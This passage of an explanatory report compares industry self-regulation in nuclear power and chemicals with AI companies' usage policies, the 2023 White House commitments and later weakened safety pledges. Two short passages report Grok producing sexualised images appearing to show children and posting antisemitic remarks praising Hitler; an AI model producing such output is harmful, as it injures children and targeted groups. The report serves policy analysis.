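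INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, responded inadequately to more inspections and several stern letters. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant shut. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's recovery plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. The episode established INPO's reputation, but INPO had pressed the company without success for more than two years before the government closed the plant.

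The National Commission credits INPO with helping to make plants safer. Emergency shutdowns became much less common, and a measure of radiation accidents fell to a sixth of its 1980s level. But the evidence about INPO's effect is weaker than the evidence about Responsible Care's, because every utility joined INPO, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC was also regulating the plants, and operators were gaining experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has complained that some inspections were not rigorous enough and that the industry pays for them.

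| Programme | Who checked | What a poor performer risked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–96 | The company itself | Pressure from other executives, and expulsion in theory | Members improved no faster than non-members |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Failing certification | No detectable effect on emissions or accidents |
| Nuclear inspections | Teams that included staff from other utilities | Dearer insurance, a shutdown or the chief executive's job | Large improvements, but no comparison group |

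Checking seems to have been useful mainly when a bad result had consequences for the company. Voluntary oversight has also gone badly wrong where the regulator did not intervene. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess many of their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman closed the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it fundamentally flawed.

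An AI company considering whether its safeguards against biological weapons are good enough is somewhat like a nuclear utility. One disaster would damage every developer, and a small number of companies run the strongest models. But American utilities mostly served separate regions, so their engineers could inspect one another's reactors without learning how to take customers. AI companies would be showing their safeguards, and possibly their unreleased models, to direct competitors. Independent auditors, whom Illinois will require from 2028, would partly solve that problem. The chemical industry's experience suggests that the consequences of a bad audit for the developer will matter a great deal.

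### The three rules in company policies

AI companies' policies broadly follow the order that Campbell's factors suggest. The table uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies from November 2026, but older ones from Google (December 2024), xAI (January 2025) and Meta (April 2025, for its Llama 4 models). Those three companies may have changed their wording since.

| Company | Sexual material involving children | Biological weapons | Hateful content |
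|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Banned, including in fiction and role-play | Banned in detail | Bans promoting hateful behaviour and discrimination |
| OpenAI | Banned, whether or not AI made any part of it | Banned along with other weapons | Bans hate-based violence, threats and harassment |
| Google | Banned | Not named, but bans on terrorism and illegal activity apply | Bans hate speech |
| Meta | Banned | Banned by reference to American law on biological weapons | Bans harassment and some discrimination |
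| xAI | Banned | Banned | No general ban |

All five companies ban sexual material involving children. Anthropic counts anyone under 18 as a child, regardless of local law, and reports the material to the authorities. OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Federal law requires online services to report apparent abuse material that they find, so this rule has the kind of outside support that Responsible Care lacked.

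Grok produced sexualised pictures that appeared to show children, despite the rule against them. Although xAI promotes itself as having fewer restrictions, it could not treat this rule as optional, and it did not defend the pictures as a legitimate product.

The biological weapons rule also has wide support, but the companies word it differently. Anthropic bans work on making a biological agent more lethal, harder to detect or more resistant to medical treatment. OpenAI lists biological weapons in a general ban on developing, obtaining or using weapons. Anthropic's wording gives a reviewer more specific criteria, although a scientist developing a vaccine may have to study the mutations that let a virus resist vaccines.

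Companies differ most on hateful content, and OpenAI has narrowed its rule over time. Its 2023 usage policies prohibited content that expressed or promoted hatred based on identity. The current text mentions hate only in connection with violence, so a hateful essay that threatens nobody would not clearly break it. ChatGPT may still refuse to help write one, because the Model Spec has separate rules on how the model treats protected groups.

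A company can also end up enforcing a limit that is not in its usage policy. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks on X after xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted posts, apologised and changed the instructions. Commercial embarrassment evidently leads companies to enforce some minimum standard, but it probably works much better against a public post praising Hitler than against milder prejudice in a private conversation.

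### The 2023 promises to the White House

A company can forbid something in its usage policy while doing little to prevent it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what companies had done to keep promises about their own conduct. Seven companies made the commitments first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

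The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the original wording. The promise to research societal risks, for example, became four indicators, one of which was whether the company took steps to protect children. For each of the 16 companies, two researchers independently scored each indicator 1 if the company's own public documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 if they did not. They counted only evidence gathered by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

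The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77, Microsoft 73, and Amazon and Meta 67 each. Apple, which had had only five months, scored 13. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. They averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the rest. This looks like the reverse of Responsible Care, whose members performed worse than outsiders. But the forum's members were also large companies with more staff to write safety documents, so the scores can't show whether membership or staffing explains the gap.

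Fifteen of the 16 companies stated publicly which uses of their models were inappropriate, which is what a usage policy does. They did much worse on commitments that required expensive or secret work. They averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights from theft, and 11 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) They averaged 34 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average was 92 percent, for marking AI-generated pictures and sound, but it is inflated because companies that made neither received full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84 percent.

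A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish evidence, and a developer has good reason not to describe its security in detail. A score of 1 could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The researchers could not tell which measures companies would have taken without the commitments.

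The scores are therefore best read as a measure of how little the public could verify. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as fulfilment, suit each company's role and require a public report, perhaps six months later. Without these requirements, a company that does very little gets nearly as much credit for signing as one that does a lot, an advantage that Responsible Care also gave its most polluting members.

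### Pledges that companies weakened

Some companies have since withdrawn or loosened other promises. In February 2025, Google revised its AI principles, dropping a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives argued that, amid global competition for leadership in AI, democracies should lead, and companies and governments should work together on national security.

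In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out how it handles severe risks such as AI helping people make biological weapons. The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

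Anthropic made the largest retreat. In 2023 it promised to pause training or releasing more powerful models if it could not put the matching safeguards in place in time. It dropped that guarantee in February 2026, citing its competitors' progress, and promised regular public reports on risk instead. A serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops and the others carry on, the most powerful models may come from the least careful companies. But Anthropic gave up the promise while competitors were pressing ahead, which is when a promise to pause is most useful.

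By keeping these pledges, the companies would have lost government contracts, sales or time. They lose far less by restricting what users may do, which may be why they have kept most of those bans. For biological weapons, the two kinds of promise are connected, because OpenAI's ban on helping to develop such weapons depends on the company's safeguards to be effective. OpenAI can relax those safeguards without changing the ban's wording, and a comparison of usage policies would not reveal the change.

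California's SB 53 makes this kind of change easier to spot. A large developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law still allows the company to weaken its framework, and the company could cite the fact that competitors weakened theirs first.
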